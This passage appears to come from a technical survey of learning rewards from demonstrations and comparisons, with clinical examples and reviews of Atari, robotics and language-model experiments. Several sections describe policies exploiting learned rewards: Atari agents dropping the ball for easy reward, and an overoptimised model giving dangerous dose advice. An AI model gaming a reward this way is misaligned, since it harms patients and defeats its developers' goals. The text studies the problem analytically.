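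The analysis first assumes only that the learner has vanishing regret, meaning her average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. An observer can then predict the best action well by naming the one she took last. When a single decision is repeated and rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, his total shortfall exceeds hers by at most 1. But no method is guaranteed to learn the sizes of the rewards, because a learner who makes no mistakes reveals only which action is best.

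The second kind of learner chooses by the softmax, using reward estimates that converge to the true values. Her continuing mistakes are informative. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the sum of the rewards is fixed, the observer's average error shrinks when he converts her overall choice frequencies into rewards. Some other guarantees for this learner remain conjectures.

The early records can still distort the estimate for a long time. Suppose the new drug is better by 1 and β is 1, so that a clinician chooses it 73 per cent of the time once she has learned this. If she chooses at random for her first 100 patients, her overall choice frequency implies a difference of 0.47 after 200 patients and 0.88 after 1,000. Discarding the first 100 records would remove the error, but the developers would have to know when she had finished learning.

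Neither assumption covers a clinician who tries a drug on three patients, sees two bad reactions and never prescribes it again. Her estimate doesn't converge on the truth because she has stopped collecting evidence. Her records will look like those of someone with a settled dislike of the drug.

### Pooled teachers with different aims

Developers often pool answers from many people and fit one reward function. Even if each person is consistent, the pooled answers may not match any one person's preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of a hospital's clinicians rank three treatments A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. They answer without error, and the developers ask about each pair equally often.

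| Treatment | Wins against the other two | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

A is the first choice of most clinicians and beats each alternative by a majority, but the fitted reward ranks B first because B has the highest average win rate. The likelihood equations make each treatment's total predicted wins equal its observed wins at the best fit. A treatment with a higher reward has more total predicted wins, so the fitted order is always the order of average win rates.

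Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that fitting one reward to people whose differences the data don't record ranks options this way. The same arithmetic explains the attention example, where B's average win rate was 64 per cent and A's was 60.

The Borda count is a reasonable rule, and B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But nobody chose the rule, and its results depend on which comparisons the developers include. If they drop C, which no clinician ranks first, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher reward. If they ask about some pairs more often than others, the equations weight those pairs more heavily, and the rewards may not follow the Borda count.

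Pooling also hides disagreement. As Fang and colleagues explain, a Bradley-Terry model can represent a split among annotators only as a smaller difference in reward. If 60 per cent firmly prefer A to B and 40 per cent firmly prefer B, the model fits a difference of 0.41, the same as if everyone slightly preferred A. A system trained on it would recommend A with mild confidence to all patients, including those whose clinician thinks A is clearly worse.

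The earlier model, which gives each item an average and a spread, separates disagreement from a small difference between items, but a single bell curve describes two opposed camps poorly. The model also needs judgements against fixed standards, which existing datasets rarely contain, so Fang and colleagues derived theirs from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. In a hospital, it would be simpler to record who gave each answer. The developers could then fit the two groups separately and let someone decide openly how to combine them.

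### When a second source helps

Skalse and Abate suggest that combining IRL with other data may reduce its sensitivity to a wrong model. The benefit depends on whether the same mistake affects both sources.

The clinician's comparisons of matched patients can correct a wrong discount factor, which her records alone cannot test, provided that β is right for both. Her records depend on how she weighs the future, but her comparisons do not. They imply that a month of treatment is worth 0.5 less than a month of observation. If the developers also know that observing is worth −2, only a discount factor of 0.9 fits her treating 53 per cent of the time.

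Demonstrations can help comparisons in the same way when attention is the problem. Suppose treatment A is better than B by 1, but the advantage is hard to see in a short summary, so her attention to it is 0.1. She will prefer A in 52.5 per cent of comparisons, which looks like indifference. If she prescribes with the full chart and enough time, her attention is 1 and she will choose A in 73 per cent of cases. The developers can take this gap as a sign that the summaries may be obscuring a relevant difference, though a difference in price or stock could also produce it.

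If she also prescribes in a hurry, both sources will give a figure of 52.5 per cent, and the developers will have no reason to doubt that she is indifferent.

The short-sighted clinician presents the same danger. She treats 30 per cent of the time because she considers only the current month. If she also judges whole courses of treatment by their first month, she will prefer the treated course 30 per cent of the time. Under a model that assumes she looks ahead, both figures will look like a strong dislike of treatment, and each new record or answer will strengthen that conclusion. Giving one source more weight than the other does not correct this, because both contain the same error. To expose it, the developers need judgements in which she has to consider the later months, such as comparisons between patients whose first months were identical.

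## Experiments with simulated teachers whose reward is known

Nobody can check an inferred reward against a clinician's true values, because no independent record of them exists. Researchers therefore often replace the person with a program. They choose a reward function and have the program give demonstrations and answer comparisons according to it. They hide the function from the learning algorithm and measure how much of it the algorithm recovers. Using a program also saves a lot of human time. Ibarz and colleagues tested a video-game procedure in hundreds of runs, and a person would need about nine hours for each full run.

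### How to score a recovered reward

Researchers usually score a learned reward by training a policy on it and measuring the policy's return, which is the total true reward it collects. A low return can mean that the learned reward is wrong, or that the policy failed to maximise it. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the algorithm that Ibarz and colleagues used reached only 4,640 points when it trained on the game score itself, while their expert averaged 33,220. A low return in that game is therefore weak evidence against a learned reward. A high return shows only that the learned reward leads to good behaviour in the environment where the policy trained.

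Another score is the share of unseen comparisons that the learned reward predicts correctly. It requires no policy training, and it is the only one of these scores that developers can also compute when the teacher is a real clinician. But the unseen pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so the score is weak evidence of how accurate the reward is in situations that only a new policy would reach.

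Researchers can also measure the distance between the learned and true reward functions directly. Correlating the raw rewards can mislead, since shaping can make two equivalent rewards look very different. EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first converts each reward into a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the standard forms over sampled transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. STARC, a family of distances that Skalse and others proposed in 2023, uses the environment's transition probabilities, which EPIC does not, and gives upper and lower bounds on how much true reward a policy could lose in the worst case. Skalse and Abate's sensitivity results use a STARC distance.

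The two can disagree completely. In the treat-or-observe example, the true rewards were −2.5 for treating and −2 for observing, while one shaped version gave 5.7 for treating and 3.5 for observing. The table compares three learned rewards with the true one. The EPIC calculation samples the states "unwell" and "recovered" equally often, and does the same for the two actions.

| Learned reward | EPIC | STARC, before resistance | Advice after resistance |
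|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 for treating, 3.5 for observing | 0.996 | 0 | Wrong |
| The same shaping, but with rewards that depend on the outcome | 0 | 0 | Right |
| As above, but with a reward of 0 for relapse instead of −9 | 0.58 | 0 | Right |

STARC gives all three a perfect score because they lead to the same policy in the original clinic. EPIC correctly penalises the first, which would result in bad advice once the drug becomes less effective. But it also penalises the third for a relapse that never happens in this model, because it samples current and next states independently, which produces impossible transitions. A hospital that expects its drugs to change would learn more from computing the return in several altered environments than from either distance alone.

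### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues ran an experiment that became the model for combining demonstrations with comparisons. Their simulated teacher preferred whichever clip earned more points, and the policy never saw the score. They tested imitation alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both with automatic labels that ranked the expert's clips above the policy's initial play. The number of comparisons ranged from 1,133 to 6,800, and each condition had three runs of 50 million steps. The table shows the average scores with 6,800 comparisons and automatic labels, alongside the scores of the expert and of a policy trained on the actual score.

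| Game | Expert | Learned reward | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The policy in the last column had an advantage over the one in the column before it, because it received a reward at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1 per cent of steps. Even so, the policy trained on the learned reward did better in Pong and Private Eye.

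Adding comparisons improved on imitation in eight games, all except Private Eye, although the paper's abstract counts seven. In six of those games, it did so no matter how few comparisons were used. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the automatic labels were present.

Demonstrations helped most in games where a beginner rarely scores. Without them, the policy made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra comparisons did not help in Hero. In Q*bert, the policy did better with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

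Poor demonstrations lowered performance. In Enduro, where the expert played badly, the policy reached about 1,600 points from comparisons alone but only 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. Gradually removing the imitation penalty raised the score in Enduro but lowered it in games that depend on demonstrations, such as Montezuma's Revenge. The automatic labels also lowered performance in Breakout, where the expert never used the best tactic, tunneling behind the wall. Developers would therefore need to know how good a demonstrator is before deciding how strongly to imitate her, but a clinician's skill is often uncertain.

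### When the policy exploits the learned reward

To test the learned rewards further, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward network from the best run in each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In no game did this policy do significantly better than one learned together with the reward, even though training on a fixed reward might seem easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The new policy learned behaviour for which the network's reward predictions were too high, so the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

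The original policy had learned to play well with the frozen network. The network's errors mattered only when a new policy, starting elsewhere, reached situations that nobody had labelled. In the ordinary procedure, the teacher soon sees such behaviour and marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent exploitation as long as the comparisons continued, though there were temporary drops in performance, especially when the labels contained mistakes. When a hospital fits a reward to old records and then optimises a policy against it, the reward is also frozen, so no new labels correct its errors.

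Part of the trouble was that the comparisons, being error-free, showed which clip scored more but not by how much, so the network could learn the size of a difference only from other pairs with intermediate scores. The network also predicted the timing of rewards imprecisely, which a policy could exploit in some games.

### LEOPARD and its competitors

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD, which ranks demonstrations above the policy's behaviour, in four simulations. Half Cheetah and Ant involve running robots, Lunar Lander involves landing a spacecraft gently, and Cliff Walking involves crossing a grid with a penalty for falling off the edge beside the path. They ran each condition with 16 random seeds and eight rounds of fitting the reward and training the policy.

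The simulated teacher compared fragments of 32 steps, or 16 in Cliff Walking, and chose between them with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. To produce demonstrations, Brown and colleagues trained several policies on the true reward, kept the best few and ranked their trajectories by true reward. To produce failed demonstrations, they trained policies on the negated true reward.

One of the two competitors fitted a reward to the demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL and then adjusted it to the comparisons. The other, Taranovic and colleagues' adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), trains a network to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, rewards the policy for resembling the demonstrations, and adds a loss term for the comparisons. The table shows the final true reward, with standard errors, when each method had both comparisons and good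 demonstrations. The competitors' results are from the best of several settings in each environment.

| Method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| IRL, then comparisons | 1,540 ± 374 | 1 ± 163 | −1,720 ± 548 | −766 ± 216 |
| AILP | 25 ± 226 | −172 ± 74 | −684 ± 32 | 150 ± 131 |

LEOPARD's lead is far too large to be chance, but the design favoured it because Brown and colleagues set the amount of feedback by finding how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well. Their version of AILP left out the original's initial exploration phase and its rule for choosing comparisons. This version did worse with demonstrations and comparisons together than with demonstrations alone in three of the four environments, falling from 554 to −172 in Cliff Walking. Having only half as many demonstrations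 may explain some of the drop, but the result also suggests that this version made poor use of the comparisons.

AILP did better at a different task in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which adapted it to generate traffic for training a simulated self-driving car. Recorded traffic served as the demonstrations, and the car's returns determined which traffic was preferred. Over five seeds, cars trained on the generated traffic had a crash rate of 0.29, compared with 0.34 for cars trained on replayed recordings. This is evidence that the method can improve training, but the experiment did not test whether it recovers anyone's reward.

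With demonstrations alone, LEOPARD did not score highest in every environment. In Cliff Walking, plain IRL scored 849 ± 102 and LEOPARD 580 ± 199, a difference that could be due to chance. The Cliff Walking figures exclude runs in which the policy kept falling off the cliff. Brown and colleagues removed two of LEOPARD's 16 runs with both demonstrations and comparisons, and between one and seven of the 16 for IRL followed by comparisons, depending on the setting. These exclusions make typical performance easier to compare, but they leave out the failures that would matter most in a setting such as a hospital.

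### Which mixtures helped

Brown and colleagues also gave LEOPARD different mixtures of feedback. They reduced the amount of each kind in a mixture, so the combination of comparisons and good demonstrations, for example, had half as much of each.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
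| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

Brown and colleagues conclude that combining kinds of feedback is often beneficial, but their figures support a weaker claim. Replacing half the demonstrations with comparisons made no clear difference in three environments and probably made results worse in Lunar Lander. The mixture was clearly better than comparisons alone only in Cliff Walking, and probably better in Ant. Its main advantage is that it never did very badly, which matters to developers who can't tell beforehand which kind of feedback will fail.

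Failed demonstrations were a poor substitute for good ones in Half Cheetah and Ant. They may have helped in Cliff Walking, where good and failed demonstrations together scored highest, although according to the paper's text the mixture of all three did. These results may not carry over to medicine, because a policy trained to earn as little reward as possible behaves very differently from a clinician who makes an honest mistake. An algorithm might learn much more from treatments that nearly worked.

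### Right answers for the wrong reason

A learned reward can predict a teacher's comparisons well by relying on a feature that only correlates with what the teacher values. Suppose patients who are doing well visit the clinic less often. A reward that is higher for patients with fewer visits would predict the clinician's judgements about other patients at the same clinic, but a planner could raise this reward by cancelling appointments.

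Tien and colleagues studied such cases systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Their learned rewards made very few errors on held-out comparisons, but policies trained on these rewards moved into situations unlike the training data, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant features that correlated with success, mistakes in the answers, and missing information about the state all made the problem worse.

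A 2026 experiment shows a milder version, in which even the behaviour is right. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers on a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network. Each driver always took the best route according to fixed weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned policies reproduced the drivers' routes exactly, and the learned rewards agreed with the true ones on at least 95 per cent of unseen pairs of routes. But some of the inferred weights were wrong. For example, one driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

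The error arose because fast roads also save fuel, so different weights explain the same routes. More records would not have helped, because the algorithm already had the drivers' complete policies. Anyone who reads the weights as a description of the driver would wrongly conclude that the driver cares about comfort almost as much as efficiency. The error would also matter if electric cars broke the link between speed and fuel use.

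In the other environment, a burning building with 1,200 possible states, the inferred weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones. The two values being weighted were professional caution and saving lives whatever the risk, which often favour different actions. The simulated firefighters also chose actions by softmax, so they made informative mistakes, while the drivers made none.

### A simulated clinic

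Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, applied the same kind of test to weighing feedback from patients' communities against feedback from physicians. No patients or physicians took part. The researchers generated 10,000 scenarios, each with a known outcome such as whether a patient takes her medication. The language model Llama 3.1 turned two texts about each scenario, one for the community's view and one for the physician's, into lists of numbers.

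A small network predicts the outcome from each list, and a single weight α combines the two predictions. At α = 1 only the community's prediction counts, and at α = 0 only the physician's. The simulated community labelled every case but mislabelled each with a set probability. The simulated physicians labelled a random subset and were biased towards saying that patients would take their medication. The algorithm adjusted α to increase agreement with these labels.

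The learned weight α shifted sensibly towards the physicians when community labels became noisier and towards the community when physicians became more biased, but it often shifted too far. Templin and colleagues also tried fixed values of α and found the lowest prediction error between about 0.4 and 0.6 in all four conditions they examined. When only one source was unreliable, however, the learned weight went close to 0 or 1. Meanwhile, the agreement score that guided the learning rose to about 0.9 and stayed there. With real feedback and no known outcome, the developers would have seen that high score and had no sign that the weight was wrong.

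The simulation also left out the conflict that motivated it, a difference in values between patients and providers. Templin and colleagues cite a study of cholesterol-lowering drugs in which patients ranked how a drug is taken and how often it is taken as the second and third most important of six attributes, while providers ranked them last. In the simulation, both groups' labels are imperfect copies of the same outcome, so the groups can differ in accuracy but not in what they want.

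### Teachers that share the learner's assumptions

LEOPARD's simulated teacher chose between fragments by the same formula that LEOPARD uses to interpret the choices. The grades in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' experiments came from the Bradley-Terry formula without error, and their algorithm fitted the same formula. Such experiments can show that an algorithm works when its assumptions hold, and they can expose bad optimisation or ambiguous data, but they cannot show that the choice model is wrong, however many seeds they use. If developers simulate a far-sighted clinician and assume far-sightedness when they interpret her decisions, they will recover her reward, but the same assumption would make the short-sighted clinician look more averse to treatment than she is.

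The simulations in *Human irrationality* gave the teacher biases that the learner did not account for, and this made inference much less accurate. The mismatches were smaller in the experiments on combined sources. For Cliff Walking, Brown and colleagues based the comparisons on a modified reward that gave credit for getting closer to the goal. Learning from comparisons alone then scored −252, about the same as standing still for all 250 steps. No condition used comparisons based on the original reward, so it is unclear whether the mismatch caused the low score.

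Ibarz and colleagues made the simulated teacher answer some comparisons wrongly at random, and in some runs they replaced it with human contractors, who mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs. When the simulated teacher made random errors at that rate, results changed little in most games but were considerably worse in Montezuma's Revenge. Training with the contractors worked nearly as well as training with the simulated teacher in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Random errors alone should not have caused the gaps in Breakout and Pong. Delay may explain part of the contractors' shortfall, because their answers arrived about every 12 rounds, while the simulated teacher's arrived after every round.

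The learned rewards suggest another cause. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes got more learned reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they rated clips lower when the character died, although the game does not penalise dying, and the policy became passive. They also favoured clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring, and as a result it got stuck in repetitive movements.

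## Experiments on language models

Researchers can compare a learned reward with a video game's score, but answers to questions usually have no such score, so experiments on language models need another judge. In most of the work below, the judge is a model, and in some of it models also produced the demonstrations or comparisons.

### Answers as demonstrations, pairs as comparisons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) describe this as a decision process. The state is the question plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. An expert's 200-token answer is therefore a demonstration of 200 decisions. The transitions are certain and fully known, so IRL avoids the error that comes from estimating them, which it faces in medicine.

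A comparison pairs two complete answers to the same question. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite reply that apologises and promises a new date. The comparison adds a second answer, which tells the student to say he was busy, and a label marking the polite reply as better.

The usual pipeline uses demonstrations and comparisons in separate stages, partly because a demonstration is not paired with a worse answer and partly because of cost. Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations are typically more expensive than comparisons, and that models trained by imitation alone tend to do worse than those then trained with reinforcement learning. But they point out that both stages maximise a likelihood and that either kind of data can inform a reward, so the separation is not statistically necessary.

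### Joint training against the staged pipeline

Li and colleagues tested AIHF, which fits one reward function to both preferences and demonstrations, on two groups of language models. The first group was Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people compared answers written by a larger language model for helpfulness and harmlessness. The dataset contains no expert answers, so they used 10,000 of the preferred answers as demonstrations. They scored the results with a publicly available reward model. The table shows the scores for the 1-billion-parameter model.

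| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.05 |
| SPIN | 0.63 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.05 |
| Staged RLHF | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.10 |
| AIHF without a separate reward model | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| AIHF | 1.17 ± 0.16 | 1.19 ± 0.07 |

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) uses only demonstrations and trains the model to favour them over its own earlier answers. Halving the number of comparisons lowered the staged pipeline's score by 0.19 points and AIHF's by only 0.02, which supports the claim that demonstrations can make up for scarce comparisons. But the scoring scale is arbitrary, so the scores don't measure how much better a reader would find the answers.

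In the second group of experiments, Li and colleagues started from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and used about 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat and 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. According to Zeng and colleagues, a commercial language model generated the UltraChat dialogues and GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so these experiments contain no direct human judgements. The available hardware could not run the full algorithm, so Li and colleagues replaced its reinforcement learning step with repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own answers.

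On six automatic tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, the starting model averaged 59.5 per cent, DPO 63.2 and AIHF 64.8. More than half of AIHF's lead over DPO came from one test, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Li and colleagues also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferred answers. AIHF's reward model averaged 72.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.2 for one fitted to comparisons alone. The whole gain came from reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 69 to 77 per cent. AIHF scored about one percentage point lower on ordinary and difficult chat, the categories closest to matters of taste.

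Joint training beat the staged pipeline in these experiments, clearly on the small models and modestly on the larger one. But tests with correct answers measure ability more than preference. The small-model result bears more directly on preferences, though its two sources of data came from the same annotators and so were unlikely to conflict.

### Rewards from demonstrations alone

Sun and van der Schaar argued in 2024 that developers could use demonstrations instead of comparisons. Comparisons are noisy because the same model writes both answers, which are often similar. They are also expensive, depend on a choice model such as Bradley-Terry, and may require showing private data to outsiders. Demonstrations, such as prescriptions based on patients' health records, often exist already. Sun and van der Schaar also claim that demonstrations always have higher quality and less noise, which is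 too strong. Experts played the game Enduro poorly, for example, and a prescription could reflect what the pharmacy had in stock.

Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations provably minimises the KL divergence from the experts' distribution of answers to the model's. This measure heavily penalises a model that gives low probability to something experts write, so the model spreads its probability to cover everything they write. The reverse divergence penalises answers that experts would not write, so the model may produce only one good kind of answer. If half the clinicians in a hospital recommend a drug and half recommend surgery, a model too simple to represent both would mix the two under the first measure and pick one under the second.

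The reversed version requires the probability that an expert would write a given answer, which nobody knows. A discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether an expert or the model wrote an answer, gets around this. If experts write an answer with probability e and the model with probability m, the best possible discriminator outputs D = e / (e + m). Then

log D − log(1 − D) = log(e / m),

which is positive for answers the model gives too rarely. Training the model to maximise this quantity reduces the reversed divergence. The discriminator thus acts as a reward function learned from demonstrations.

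A discriminator may learn to recognise the experts' answers by their punctuation or length, and a language model trained to maximise the discriminator's score will then copy those features. To avoid this, Sun and van der Schaar trained the discriminator on two sets of answers from the same model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after.

Later work keeps the expert's answers but updates the reward as the model changes. In an experiment using only demonstrations, Zeng and colleagues labelled UltraChat answers as better than the model's own, fitted a reward, trained the model on it and repeated these steps. The model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions usually graded by GPT-4, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN, which does not fit an explicit reward, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second. The explicit reward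 may explain the difference, but a single failed run could equally be due to poor settings.

Two methods from 2025 apply the idea to reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) inferred a reward for individual tokens from experts' worked solutions to school mathematics problems, then used it to train models and to choose among their attempts. They judged the attempts against the correct answers. RARO is meant for problems where no program can check which answer is right, and it trains a critic to tell an expert's answer from the model's.

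*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, the most direct test of whether an interpretable reward can be learned from demonstrations. PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the answer's length and the shares of several topics. A logistic discriminator learns which combinations of these numbers distinguish demonstrations from the model's answers, and the logarithm of the discriminator's output is the reward. Each coefficient belongs to a named feature or a product of features, so developers can see what earns a high score.

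Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for the main experiments, 4,000 answers split between adult and child audiences. Each audience had its own discriminator. Another language model, Gemma 3, supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained model's answers with those of the original 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. It judged each pair in both orders, and Wiliński and colleagues excluded pairs where its verdict changed. The table shows the share of remaining comparisons each method won.

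| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, with demonstrations as the preferred answers | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximising the average of Gemma's two scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Applying PARED after imitation improved on imitation alone for both audiences. When PARED started from the original model, its learned combination of features did no better than the average of Gemma's two scores, and imitation beat both. With only 500 demonstrations, however, imitation had a win rate of 57.9 per cent, compared with 64.6 per cent for PARED from the original model and 65.5 per cent for PARED after imitation.

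The discriminator was better at recognising demonstrations than at choosing good answers. It scored demonstrations for children higher than a model's answers in 91 per cent of comparisons. But when it picked the best of 16 candidates from one model, its choice beat a random candidate in only 63 per cent of decided cases for children and 54 per cent for adults. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the candidates were too similar for selection to help much. A clinician's reward function must also make this harder kind of comparison, because it has to rank several reasonable treatments for one patient.

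### Reconstructing a trained model's reward

If researchers first train a language model on a known reward, they can treat its answers as demonstrations and check whether a method recovers that reward. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train the models to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' output.

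Joselowitz and colleagues paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the model before training. They then fitted a reward, a weighted sum of the language model's internal features, to score the non-toxic text higher, with a heavier penalty when the toxic text scored higher. Their choice of pairs built in the information that toxicity was the quality that mattered. An auditor who didn't know what a model had been trained for wouldn't know to choose such pairs.

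They report accuracies of 84 per cent for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. These figures measure agreement with human toxicity labels, not with the reward they were trying to recover. On the held-out test sentences, the larger model's reconstructed reward correctly classified 74 per cent of non-toxic sentences and 95 per cent of toxic ones, about 85 per cent overall, but it agreed with the true reward model on only 72 per cent. A failed reconstruction that called every sentence non-toxic agreed with the true reward model on 64 per cent.

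The reconstruction detected toxicity but did not recover the particular standard used in training. In 14.6 per cent of the test cases, it matched the human label when the true reward did not. This would improve a toxicity filter, but it is an error here because a reconstruction should reproduce the true reward's mistakes. For example, a hospital that wants to know how its clinician judges cases needs a reconstruction that includes her mistakes.

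Joselowitz and colleagues compared the rewards from 60 successive rounds of fitting and found no unique solution. Eight of the rewards classified toxicity about equally well but assigned very different numbers. Some gave toxic text large penalties, and others gave non-toxic text large rewards. They see this as a strength, since each version might represent a different human preference. But a single classifier had produced the behaviour, so the rewards varied because the data did not determine a single one, not because people's views differed.

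They also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. In the smaller model, the chance of toxic output fell from 12.4 per cent to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent under the true reward. In the larger model, it fell from 23.7 per cent to 22.3 per cent with the reconstructed reward and 22.2 per cent with the true one. This close match means little, because even the true reward barely changed the larger model's behaviour. IRL can recover a reward only to the extent that the behaviour reflects it, and when the original training had failed altogether, training the smaller model on the reconstructed reward raised the chance of toxic output to 16.5 per cent.

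### Overoptimisation

Optimising a language model against a reward model can make its answers worse, even if the reward model ranks ordinary answers well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of a human to label pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

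Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. When the system picked the best of n answers according to the proxy, the change in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the rationality coefficient. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. Since d is a square root, four times the best divergence wipes out the whole gain. For reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d), with a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the fall. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score achievable at a given divergence, and acted much like stopping early.

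In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) explained why a reward function's accuracy on the training distribution offers limited protection against bad policies. If the data cover every situation and action, a small enough average error guarantees low regret, meaning a small shortfall from the best policy. But how small the error must be depends on how often the data include the rarest actions. For any fixed error, however small, there are data distributions under which a reward function stays within that error but the policy that maximizes it is still very bad. They proved similar results for training with a KL penalty.

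A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model answers clinicians' questions about doses. Of its answers, 89.9 per cent are ordinary, with a true reward of 0.5, and 10 per cent are excellent, with a true reward of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 per cent recommend a dangerous dose and have a true reward of 0. The learned reward is correct except that it gives the dangerous answers 1 instead of 0, so its average error is 0.001. The table shows the effect of weakening the KL penalty λ, calculated with the formula for the best policy under that penalty.

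| λ | Share of dangerous answers | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 60% | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 1.00 | less than 0.01 |

Among these settings, λ = 0.05 gives the highest average true reward, but one answer in fourteen is then dangerous, which no hospital would accept. The developers would probably not notice the error beforehand, because a sample of 1,000 answers from the original model has a 37 per cent chance of containing no dangerous ones.

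The scale of the reward matters here, although it doesn't matter in many of the identifiability results. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so two of Joselowitz and colleagues' equally accurate reconstructions could move a model to very different points on this curve.

One remedy is to collect new judgements as the model changes. At λ = 0.05, a sample of 50 new answers would contain at least one dangerous answer 97 per cent of the time, and a clinician who saw it could correct the reward. PARED refits its discriminator to the model's recent answers, which is meant to give a similar benefit without new labels. If a feature becomes common in those answers but stays rare in the demonstrations, it loses its reward. However, an answer better than any demonstration may also lose reward because it is different.

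Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that using a few readable features doesn't solve the problem, since they found a shortcut through answer length. Gemma's scores were also more useful as evidence about the demonstrations than as a training goal. After imitation, training on Gemma's average score reduced the win rate from 79.0 to 73.8 per cent. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the rate fell for both audiences.

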